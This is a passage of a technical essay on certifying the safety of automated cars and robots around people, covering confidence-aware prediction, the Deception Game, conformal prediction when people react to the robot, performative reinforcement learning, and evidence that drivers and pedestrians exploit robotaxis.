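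Regulators can supplement fault with measures of harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that regulating only foreseeable and preventable collisions implies that some risk will remain. A regulator could cap that risk with a limit on injuries per million kilometres, whoever is at fault. The car at the crossing would then fail once injuries exceeded the limit. But to certify in advance that a car will stay under the limit, its engineers would again have to predict how people will behave around it.

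## Narrowing the worst case by learning during the encounter

A worst-case proof needs a control bound that covers everyone the car might meet. In the earlier example, a car that must be safe around runners has to brake 26 m from a walker, although 14 m would have been enough. The car can reduce this caution by watching the particular person. It starts with a wide bound, drops the actions that the person's behaviour makes improbable, and plays the game against the worst action that remains. Its safety then depends partly on how fast and how accurately it learns.

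### Trusting a model less when it predicts badly

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a small drone a model of a person walking to a known goal. The probability that the person takes action u in state x is proportional to

exp(β Q(x,u))

where Q is higher for actions that lead to the goal by a shorter route. Researchers usually interpret β as the person's rationality. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and at high β they nearly always take the shortest route. Fisac and colleagues interpret it instead as the drone's confidence in its model, because someone who seems irrational may just be walking round a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about.

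The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose there are only two values, 10 and 0.05, equally likely at first, and that veering off the direct route lowers Q by 0.5 compared with walking straight. The model gives veering a probability of 0.7% if β is 10 and 49% if β is 0.05. A single veer therefore cuts the probability that β is 10 from 50% to 1.3%, and the region the drone has to avoid grows immediately. It then takes seven straight steps to bring that probability back above 50%, so confidence falls faster than it recovers, which helps safety.

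Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people had to avoid a spill missing from the drone's map, the drone that inferred β stayed further from them and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, the drone that inferred β kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

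The planner rejects any point on a path where the collision probability exceeds 1%. But it treats the risk at the worst moment as the risk of the whole path, while five independent moments at 1% each would carry a combined risk of almost 5%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but they expect frequent replanning to compensate. The model also assumes that people don't react to the drone, an assumption that can't be tested by replaying a recording.

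*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) made such predictions about 300 times faster by simulating many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. The robot updates its predictions 125 times a second and has driven among several people, whereas earlier demonstrations involved at most two people and a slow robot. It still chooses from a finite list of goals and values of β. Like the drone, it keeps its present belief fixed when it predicts several seconds ahead, so it doesn't account for what it would learn in that time.

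### Detecting who leads

Drivers react to one another, and a merging car can crash if both drivers expect to lead. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the car infers the other driver's role along with β. It solves the leader-follower game twice, once with the human as leader and once with the human as follower, and updates a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β.

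To set the control bound, the car considers possible human trajectories over the next two seconds and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less. The highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining trajectories become the bound for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. If the driver fits neither role, the belief shifts to low β, all trajectories become about equally likely, and the bound widens towards everything the other car can physically do.

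Tian and colleagues measured how often the safety controller overrode the planner, as a percentage of time steps:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full bound | Roundabout, learned bound | Motorway, full bound | Motorway, learned bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Distracted, constant controls | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

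The learned bound greatly reduced overrides when the driver fitted the model but hardly reduced them when the driver was distracted. No collisions occurred, but each figure comes from only 20 simulated encounters, so the result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

Both parts of the belief mattered. When Tian and colleagues removed β, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. When they kept β but modeled the driver as ignoring the car, the controller intervened in 24.7% of time steps even with a cooperative driver, about as often as with the full bound. It intervened this often because it treated the driver's ordinary reactions to the car's movements as evidence that the model was wrong.

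The researchers also replayed 200 real traffic interactions. The learned bound flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full bound did, but human drivers still entered states it ruled out. Even a bound based on what the other driver went on to do was more cautious than real driving. This may mean the method is still too cautious, or that drivers routinely rely on one another not to do the worst thing possible.

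### The Deception Game

Once Tian and colleagues' car has narrowed the bound, its safety calculation assumes that the bound will stay the same for the next two seconds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, made learning part of the game. Each person has a hidden type θ from a finite list, and each type has a known set of allowed actions D_θ(x). The robot's belief p assigns a probability to each type. The state of the game is z = (x, p), which combines the physical state with the belief and changes as follows:

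F(z,u,d) = (f(x,u,d), L(p,y))

As before, f gives the next physical state, u is the robot's action and d is the person's. L is the robot's learning rule and y is what it observes of the person's action. If L is Bayes' rule, the new p(θ) is proportional to the old one times the probability that a person of type θ would take that action. Every movement a person makes therefore changes both their position and the robot's belief about their type.

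The control bound D(z) contains every action allowed to at least one type whose probability is ε or more. The recursion for the safety value becomes

V(z) = min{g(x), max_u min_{d in D(z)} V(F(z,u,d))}

Hu and colleagues' full equation also requires the robot to reach a target and allows for physical disturbances and sensor noise. Wherever V is at least zero, the robot can stay safe, provided that each of the person's actions lies in D(z) at the time. This condition, the inference hypothesis, means that people act only in ways the robot already considers sufficiently plausible. The robot's belief does not physically restrain people, so the hypothesis holds only if the robot recognises a dangerous type before the person does something only that type would do. With ε = 0, the game becomes an ordinary worst-case game against all the listed types.

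In their running example, a car doesn't know whether someone crossing the road is walking or riding a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled scooter. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction.

Suppose the car in that example gives the Segway a probability of 10%, ε is 20%, and each half-second of approaching at 2 m/s multiplies the odds of a Segway by 1.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:6 and then to 1:4, so the probability reaches 20% after one second. Under the inference hypothesis, the person can move at 8 m/s only after that second. The car needs 10 m and 2 s to stop, and the person can cover 2 m in the first second and 8 m in the next, so the safe gap is 10 + 2 + 8 = 20 m.

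A planner that ignored the Segway because it was below the threshold would wait until 14 m, which is too late if the rider speeds up after one second. If the rider goes at 8 m/s immediately, the hypothesis is false and 20 m is not enough either, as the car is still travelling at 3.1 m/s when they collide.

### Why the opponent hides its type

The worst-case opponent benefits from keeping both types plausible, because the car has to guard against both. Hu and colleagues' learning rule compares the person's velocity with the average for each type, which is 0 m/s across the road for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a Segway rider. If the rule assumes the same spread around both averages, crossing at 2 m/s fits both types equally well and the car's belief doesn't change.

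The car can also act to find out the person's type. In one simulation, the human alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for 4.4 seconds. The car then turned left, and the human moved to block it in a direction only a pedestrian could take. This ruled out the Segway, so the car turned right and passed in front of the human.

Research on games in which only one player has private information shows when hiding it helps that player. In an example from *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024), the informed player hides which target it wants until a set time and then heads for it. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, proved for one class of games that any equilibrium has a phase in which both possible types of the informed player move alike, followed by a phase in which each type uses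 its full ability. Either phase can have zero length. In a pursuit game where the players' advantages changed over time, the informed player did best by revealing its type partway through.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) presents a solver for such games that doesn't need to divide continuous movement into a list of actions. A pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb can be as hard for a car to classify as one who is trying to deceive it, though few pedestrians try to.

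### What the assumption buys

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified crossing with five state variables, which they could solve accurately on a grid. They compared the Deception Game with three other planners. The optimistic planner guards only against the most probable type, the contingency planner drops types with a probability below ε and guards against the rest, and the robust planner guards against every listed type throughout. Each planner had the same 1,000 random scenarios, and a trial counted as a failure if the car hit the human or left the road:

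| Planner | Failures, hypothesis true | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game was as safe as the robust planner and 25% faster. To break the hypothesis, Hu and colleagues let the human take actions from types that the car considered as little as 5% likely, below its 20% threshold. The Deception Game then failed about as often as the contingency planner, while the robust planner still never failed.

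The car saves 1.5 seconds by relying on its own inference. Suppose that failure occurs in 3.3% of encounters where the hypothesis is false, and that the limit is 1 in 10,000, as at the invented crossing. The hypothesis can then be false in at most 0.3% of encounters. Lowering ε to 5% would have covered this human but made the car more cautious with everyone else.

The full problem has 18 state variables, including beliefs about nine possible goals, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution. They ran another 1,000 trials for each planner against each of four simulated humans. The table gives the failure rates:

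| Simulated human | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive adversary, hypothesis true | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive adversary, hypothesis may break | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Imperfect walker heading for a goal | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against relying on the hypothesis. When the adversary was free to break it, the Deception Game failed more than four times as often as the robust planner. But the robust planner's caution often kept it from completing the task. It left the task incomplete in more than 80% of trials against each adversary and in 54.5% against the ordinary walker, counting both failures and trials that ran past ten seconds. The Deception Game did best against that walker, who probably resembles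 most pedestrians more than the adversaries do.

The first row also shows that the learned solution is not exact, because in theory a car that starts in the safe set should never fail while the hypothesis holds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety with this approximation.

### Certifying the car without the hypothesis

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) addresses both problems, the unreliable hypothesis and the inexact solution. Hu ran the 18-variable system against a fixed adversary 20,000 times and used conformal prediction, a statistical method discussed later, to certify a safety level of 97.34% from the results. Inference failed in 475 runs (2.4%), and 338 of those ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other 19,525. Inference had therefore failed in 77% of the unsafe runs.

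Hu then trained a classifier to predict, from the start of an encounter, whether the car's inference would stay correct throughout. It rejected about 4.7% of starting situations, where the car would switch to a more cautious filter or hand control to a human driver, if one is present. For the remaining situations, the certified level rose to 99.21%, which still allows one failure in about 127 encounters. Inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 unsafe runs that remained.

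This certificate replaces the inference hypothesis with other assumptions. It applies to the particular adversary in the simulations, although Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures. It also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the distribution of encounters, and Hu warns that the guarantee may not hold if they do.

### People who are not on the list, and people who change

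A Segway rider who turns round and rides back across the road at 5 m/s is outside both sets of allowed actions, because the listed rider moves in only one direction. Setting ε to zero would not help, since the robust planner covers only the listed types. Tian and colleagues' method handles this better because its bound widens when nothing on its list explains the driver's behavior. The designers of a Deception Game could add a catch-all type that may do anything, but its probability would drop whenever the person behaved normally and could fall below ε just before the type was needed.

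A longer list doesn't solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues also replaced their types with 64 trajectories from a neural predictor trained on Waymo's driving data. At the one intersection they studied, small deviations by the adversary could quickly cause a large shift in the car's belief.

People may also change type because of the robot. Someone waiting at the kerb may decide to cross when they see the car slow down. The longer they have waited, the more confident the car may be that they will stay there. At the rate in the example, a type whose probability had fallen to 0.1% would take seven seconds to get back above 20%. Fisac and colleagues reduce this delay by letting the belief drift gradually back towards equal probabilities, so old observations count for less. This also makes the car less certain about people who haven't changed.

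Hu and colleagues describe one encouraging encounter, in which their car began with 92% confidence that a person would not cross. The person crossed and then abruptly turned back, contrary to the car's hypothesis. The Deception Game still avoided a collision, while the optimistic and contingency planners crashed and the robust planner stopped and ran out of time. But this was only one encounter, and the failure rate in the larger test was 36.4%.

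Pandya and colleagues suggest that a robot arm using SLIDE, the method described earlier for a partner who may switch goals, should change to the worst-case controller when predictions of the person become poor. The robot would still have to detect the poor predictions early enough to escape.

Slower adaptation can make the inference hypothesis false more often even if the software works as designed. At the invented crossing, suppose the car begins each encounter by giving a 2% probability to the person stepping out, and ε is 20%. Anyone who steps out without warning violates the hypothesis, because 2% is below ε. If the share of people who step out rises from 2% to 30%, and the same proportion of them give no warning, violations become 15 times as frequent. The engineers can raise the starting probability to 30%, which puts stepping out back inside the bound, but the car then has to approach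 everyone at the kerb as though they might step out, until they show that they won't.

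## Statistical guarantees when a new policy changes people's behaviour

Conformal prediction, which Hu used to certify a car against one fixed simulated adversary, turns a record of past prediction errors into a safety margin. It works without a list of pedestrian types or a theory of how people decide, provided that future errors resemble past ones. They may stop doing so as soon as the car starts using the new margin.

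### A tube around the forecast

Suppose a program has forecast the paths of 99 pedestrians, and engineers have recorded their actual paths. Each pedestrian's score is the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions at any moment. The engineers use the 90th smallest score as the radius r of a tube around the forecast for the next pedestrian. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is therefore no larger than r, and the pedestrian stays inside the tube, with a probability of at least 90%. With N past paths and a permitted failure probability α, the radius is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. In the "split" version of the method, the engineers keep these paths separate from the data used to train the predictor.

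The car then plans a route that stays at least r plus the required separation from the forecast position at every step. Lars Lindemann and colleagues applied this to motion planning in 2023. The predictor can be any neural network, since a poor one only makes r larger.

The 90% is an average over the data sets the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a radius that covers fewer than 90% of the people who come later. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a slightly higher score. With 1,000 paths, it takes the 939th score instead of the 901st, which gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. Stricter targets need far more data. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit at the invented crossing, the paper's formula needs about 150 million paths, and even an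 exact calculation needs about 30,000.

### Why the radius does not stay valid

Suppose the engineers collected their data while the car passed pedestrians at a distance of 3 m. The tube's radius comes out at 0.5 m and the required separation is 0.8 m, so the car now passes 1.3 m from where it expects pedestrians to be. People who ignored the car at 3 m step aside at 1.3 m, and many leave the tube. The engineers can measure the errors again and widen the tube, but the wider tube changes the car's route, and people respond to the new route too.

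Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The pedestrians here are only reactive agents, and their response rule μ(b|s,a) has not changed. But the car's actions have changed, so the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable, and more data from the old policy would not help.

### Correcting the radius for the next policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the radius in episodes. In each one, the car follows a policy π, here a planned sequence of controls for the whole encounter, and the engineers measure q, the radius that would have been enough for that policy. They then allow for the effect of changing it. Let β be the greatest distance by which a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's controls. Switching to π_next can then raise any score by at most β‖π_next − π‖, where the double bars stand for the largest difference between the two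 plans at any step. The next radius must satisfy

r_next ≥ q + β‖π_next − π‖

The difficulty is that π_next itself depends on r_next. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, planning a new route for each candidate. A quicker way is to assume that the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. With κ = βL, the condition becomes

r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|

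If q is at most r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). If q is larger than r, it is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), provided κ is below 1.

Suppose the present radius is 2 m, the measured q is 1.2 m and κ is 0.25. The next radius is (1.2 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.36 m. It is 0.16 m larger than q because narrowing the tube by 0.64 m may shift people's paths by 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16 m. If the next measured q were 1.5 m, the radius would rise to 1.55 m.

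The radius settles if κ is below 1/3. Each update multiplies the radius's distance from its final value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is two-thirds when κ is 0.25. A persistent measurement error of 5 cm could still leave the radius up to 20 cm off. The guarantee for each episode does not depend on the radius having settled, which matters because people meet the car before it settles.

The first radius has to be safe before the method starts. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for every policy the car might follow, which amounts to a worst-case bound. The method then lets the car drive less cautiously as data come in.

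The constant β is harder to obtain. The paper's formula compounds the possible effect at every time step. For the car-and-pedestrian test described below, it gives a β of about 190, even if one counts only positions at least 0.8 m apart. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s would then widen the tube by 19 m, although the car cannot push this simulated pedestrian more than 5 m off course in the whole run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative, and propose estimating β and L from responses observed at a range of radii. On a real street, collecting those responses could mean trying small radii on people before anyone has certified those radii.

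### Two simulated tests

In the first test, a car passes a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 m/s and veers away as the car comes near. The forecast deliberately leaves out the veering. The target was 90% coverage, and each episode had 1,000 runs. With the corrected update, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled near 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target or above. Two other rules kept a fixed radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage fell almost to zero. One was calibrated only in the first episode, and the other on pedestrians who did not react to the car. Coverage also fell almost to zero under a naive rule that sets the next radius to q, but it recovered once the radius settled.

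Coverage probably fell so far because the pedestrian veers by nearly the same amount in every run, so a tube that is slightly too narrow leaves almost everyone outside it. The simulated pedestrian always veers away from the car, so someone outside the tube is usually further from the car than forecast, and the low coverage does not mean that the car hit almost everyone. Pedestrians who sometimes stepped towards the car would have made a harder test.

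In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others, and the radius started at 8 m. The first measured q was about 1.31 m, so with κ set at 0.6 the update gives a radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After five updates the radius was 1.02 m, and the quadcopter made faster progress towards its goal. But no quadcopter collided under any rule, including the naive one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having been trained together to avoid collisions, so that a change in one policy had little effect on the rest. The test therefore shows that the correction can make a robot more efficient, but provides little evidence about whether it makes a robot safer.

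A κ of 0.6 is also well above 1/3, so the theorem did not guarantee that the radius would settle. The radius probably settled because q stayed below it. When q is below the radius, the proof gives a smaller factor, 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 here.

Each update also carries a 5% risk that the data are misleading. Over 20 updates, the theory guarantees only about a 36% chance that all the bounds are valid, though the true chance is probably much higher because the corrections are conservative.

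### Recalibrating until the radius settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a simpler loop without β. The robot drives with its current margins, the engineers recalibrate on the resulting paths, and a smoothing filter moves the margins most of the way to the new values. The loop stops when the margins hardly change. Binny and Dixit prove that the loop converges if a change in the distribution of paths leads, after recalibration and replanning, to a smaller change in the next distribution. Their guarantee applies only at the end of this process.

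They tested the loop with simulated vehicles crossing a circle. With two vehicles, only one used margins, and the target was to miss at most 15% of positions. With three, all of them used margins and the target was 10%:

| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Missed positions | Success | Collisions, three vehicles | Missed positions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
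| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too lax with three. One cannot tell in advance which kind of error interaction will cause. Repeated calibration brought the error rate much closer to the target, but with three vehicles slightly too many positions still fell outside the margins unless the predictor was also retrained. When Binny and Dixit ran that version for longer, its margins began to change again, so the point where it had stopped was unstable.

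The loop also starts with no margin. In the two-vehicle test, the policy without a margin collided in 43% of runs, so a first batch of 250 runs would contain about 107 collisions. This is acceptable in a simulator, but with real pedestrians the engineers would have to start from a large radius, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

Another way to avoid experimenting on people is to simulate their response before the robot moves. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would react, measures the prediction errors in the simulation, and plans again with radii based on those errors. With ten simulated people, the tubes contained 93% of paths, compared with 85% when the radii were calibrated on crowds without a robot. Both figures were above the 75% that the method guarantees for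 one person over five time steps, and the robot reached its goal about equally often with either set of radii.

Their collision guarantee also requires the loop to converge. The guaranteed probability of safety falls by 5 percentage points for every person at every step, so with ten people and five steps it is below zero. The same crowd model, ORCA, generated both the calibration data and the test crowds. Huang and colleagues expect real people, who will not follow the model exactly, to require more rounds of planning and simulation.

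### Two methods from 2026

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the error in a safety value instead of the error in a position. Conformal risk control limits the average amount by which this error exceeds a margin, and a neural network adjusts the margin to the situation. In simulated crowds, the robot collided in 3.0% of runs with the adjustable margin, 10.2% with a fixed margin, and 38.8% with a safety filter that ignored uncertainty about people. It reached its goal in 84.8% of runs with the adjustable margin, but in only 31.6% with the fixed one.

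But the model of human behaviour came from recordings of pedestrians with no robots present. The method therefore assumes that people treat a robot much as they treat one another. The tests could not check this assumption because they simulated people with the same kind of model. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the method will perform worse if behaviour shifts after deployment, and that it missed its target of 99% safety.

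*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates its predictions while the robot moves. The region predicted for a person tends to grow when the person strays outside it and shrink when they stay inside. The planner proposes a route, and a separate check accepts it only if it stays clear of all the regions. Otherwise the robot looks for another route that passes, and brakes if there is none. In simulations with up to 12 pedestrians, the robot succeeded in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%, though each figure comes from only ten runs. The team also ran the method on a four-legged robot.

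The proof does not depend on why people's behaviour changes, so it would hold even if they were learning. But it bounds only the long-run average of violations, so a robot that was safe in empty corridors could meet the bound even if it failed whenever it entered a crowd. The bound also includes an allowance that shrinks so slowly that halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Cases in which the robot lost track of someone, or had no action that passed the check, must be added to the bound. If the regions become too large for any action to pass, the calibration still meets its target, but the robot has no certified action.

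### The environment as a function of the policy

Binny and Dixit adapted their loop from performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed this idea as a machine-learning framework in 2020, and Mandal and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning, where both the rewards and the transition model P_π depend on the deployed policy. Let V(π′, π) be the total reward of policy π′ in the environment that forms in response to π. A policy π is stable if no other policy has a higher reward in the environment that π creates, so that π′ = π maximises V(π′, π). A policy π is optimal if it maximises V(π, π), which accounts for the environment each policy would create.

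Engineers can look for a stable policy by repeated retraining. They deploy a policy, measure the changed environment, find the best policy as though that environment were fixed, and deploy the result. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges if the environment responds weakly enough to the policy and the objective includes a strong enough penalty on concentrating on a few states and actions. Their theorem can require a penalty so strong that it would largely override the task. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a sensitivity of only 0.01 in the transition model, the penalty's weight must be about 1.9 million, although the total discounted reward is at most 10 if the reward at each step is at most 1.

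Much weaker penalties worked in their experiment. One agent moved through a grid and retrained each round. Other agents could overrule its moves and responded to its policy by a fixed rule. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining settled when the other agents responded gradually, but not when they switched sharply to whichever action was slightly better.

### Why stable means neither optimal nor safe

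Mandal and colleagues show that a stable policy need not be optimal, using an example with one state and two actions. If the agent takes action A a fraction θ of the time, A's reward is 0.5 − εθ and B's is 0.5 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number, say 0.2. Always taking B is stable because it earns 0.5 and A would earn the same. But taking A a quarter of the time raises B's reward to 0.55 and lowers A's to 0.45, for an average of 0.525. Repeated retraining would lead the agent back to always taking B, because B's reward is higher than A's, and both rewards would then return to 0.5.

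*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that reaches the optimum under the paper's assumptions. The algorithm tries small variations of the policy, compares the rewards after the environment has responded to each, and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves them. For a car, this would mean deploying many slightly different policies and waiting each time for people to respond.

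Neither kind of policy is necessarily safe, because the objective contains no safety constraint. Behaviour at the invented crossing may well be stable once people learn that the car always stops. They then have no reason to change, and retraining may keep the car stopping for them, so the collision risk stays above the certified limit.

The radius methods avoid part of this problem because their planner must stay clear of the tube. If the radius converges, the tube covers people's paths with the chosen probability under the resulting policy. But 90% coverage can still leave 10% of paths outside the tube, far above a limit of 1 in 10,000.

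### People may react but not learn

Except for the long-run average guarantee in CoCoNav, these guarantees assume a response rule that does not change over time. Most also assume that the rule is smooth, so that a small change in the car's policy causes only a small change in people's behaviour. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross does not respond smoothly. If driving 0.1 m/s slower makes them step out, their path may shift by 4 m, so β must be at least 40.

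Binny and Dixit's condition is less strict in one respect, because it applies to the whole distribution of paths. One person may change their mind abruptly as long as the share of people who do so changes gradually. But a small change in that share can still make the radius jump. If 9% of people step out unexpectedly, a 90% tube can exclude all of them and be half a metre wide. If the share rises to 11%, the tube has to include some of them and may need to be several metres wide.

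The guarantee fails if people keep learning, even if every response is smooth. The correction β‖π_next − π‖ covers only people's reactions to changes in the car's policy. Once the radius has settled, the policy stays the same and the correction is zero, but people can go on learning about the car, as they did at the crossing. Fresh measurements would reveal the resulting change in behaviour only after it had happened. To maintain the guarantee between calibrations, the engineers would have to add a margin for how much behaviour can change in that time, and the theory does not give the size of that margin.

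## Do people change their behaviour around robots? Evidence from robotaxis

At the invented crossing, people learned that the car always stops, and the share who stepped out in front of it rose from 2% to 30%. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) predicted a similar change on real streets. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) have since driven tens of millions of miles in American cities, so researchers can begin to check the prediction. Most of their studies find that people treat automated cars differently, but the differences tend to be small and vary from person to person. None of these studies tracks how behaviour changes on the same streets as the number of robotaxis grows.

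### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

Millard-Ball compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither gives way. Suppose a pedestrian saves 10 seconds by crossing first, and considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds (about four months). Crossing first is worthwhile only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below one in a million. If the car always stops, the pedestrian should always cross.

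According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the research, pedestrians could act with impunity around such risk-averse cars. This might make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but it would also slow the cars and could discourage people from adopting them. Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050 in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*.

The forecast is about people adapting to automated cars. Crossing because an approaching car is slowing down does not show such adaptation, since the same person would do so in front of a human driver. To exploit an automated car, a person has to recognise that it is automated and expect it to stop even though it has not yet shown any sign of doing so.

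### What the experiments found

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, separated what people expect of an automated car from how it drives. On a straight road in the Netherlands, 18 men in their own cars repeatedly met a Toyota Prius, always driven by the same professional driver. In some runs the Prius had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. As it approached at 40 km/h, each participant lowered a hand to mark the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it.

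The participants accepted significantly shorter gaps when the Prius looked automated. Some of them then read that the car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately, and their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Others read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their gaps hardly changed. When following the Prius, about half the participants kept further back if it looked automated and half kept closer, with no significant difference overall.

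This is good evidence that expectations alone can change behaviour, because the Prius drove in much the same way throughout. But lowering a hand is much less risky than pulling out, and 12 of the 18 men worked in science, technology or engineering.

Driving simulator studies have had mixed results. Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, found that drivers in a hurry merged in front of automated cars more readily than in front of human drivers. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, found that when drivers recognised cars as automated, they wanted larger gaps if the cars drove aggressively than if the cars drove defensively. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed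 their behaviour, but in different ways, so the size of the effect remains unclear. In a pilot study by the British transport consultancy TRL, most drivers based their decisions on the size of the gap and whether it seemed safe. TRL suggested that these drivers knew too little about automated cars to treat them differently, and that some might adapt as the cars became more common.

Fewer realistic tests have involved pedestrians. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of an automated car, while a human operator stood ready to stop it. The car hit nobody, but the operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians in those cases all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. They took more risks because they trusted a safeguard, much as Millard-Ball predicted,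 although here the safeguard was a person. In the game model that best fitted the pedestrians' choices, a crash was only as bad as a 3-second delay, which suggests they didn't really expect the car to hit them.

Surveys suggest the same, but they are weaker evidence because people may not do what they say they would. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers.

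### Drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars

The largest robotaxi dataset comes from Waymo, which publishes sensor recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses these recordings to compare 706 cases of human drivers cutting in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 cases of them cutting in front of other human drivers.

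The median gap was 7.6 m in front of a Waymo and 9.6 m in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cases with similar speeds. But the effect is small. In a random pair of cases, one from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter only about 57% of the time. Gaps under 5 m, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of a Waymo (9% against 14%).

Alhuraish and colleagues also found that drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, while those who cut in front of a human driver were typically going 3.8 km/h faster than that driver. They take this as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. But a driver going faster than the car behind is pulling away from it, so a short gap is less dangerous than it looks.

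The comparison also can't establish why the gaps differ. The human drivers could be up to 75 m from the Waymo and in different traffic, and the Waymo tends to leave more room, which may affect how others cut in. The dataset first appeared in 2021, when few drivers had much experience of robotaxis, so it is probably little help in showing what they have learned since.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep an extra 2 m of space when others might cut in. This is a reasonable correction for the gaps they measured, but the extra space could lead more drivers to cut in. Engineers would have to measure the gaps again after the change, as with the prediction tubes in the previous section.

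Some drivers openly say they exploit the cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes Riley Rojas, who goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn: "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." This is the reasoning in Millard-Ball's model, but one driver's video doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

### More assertive cars

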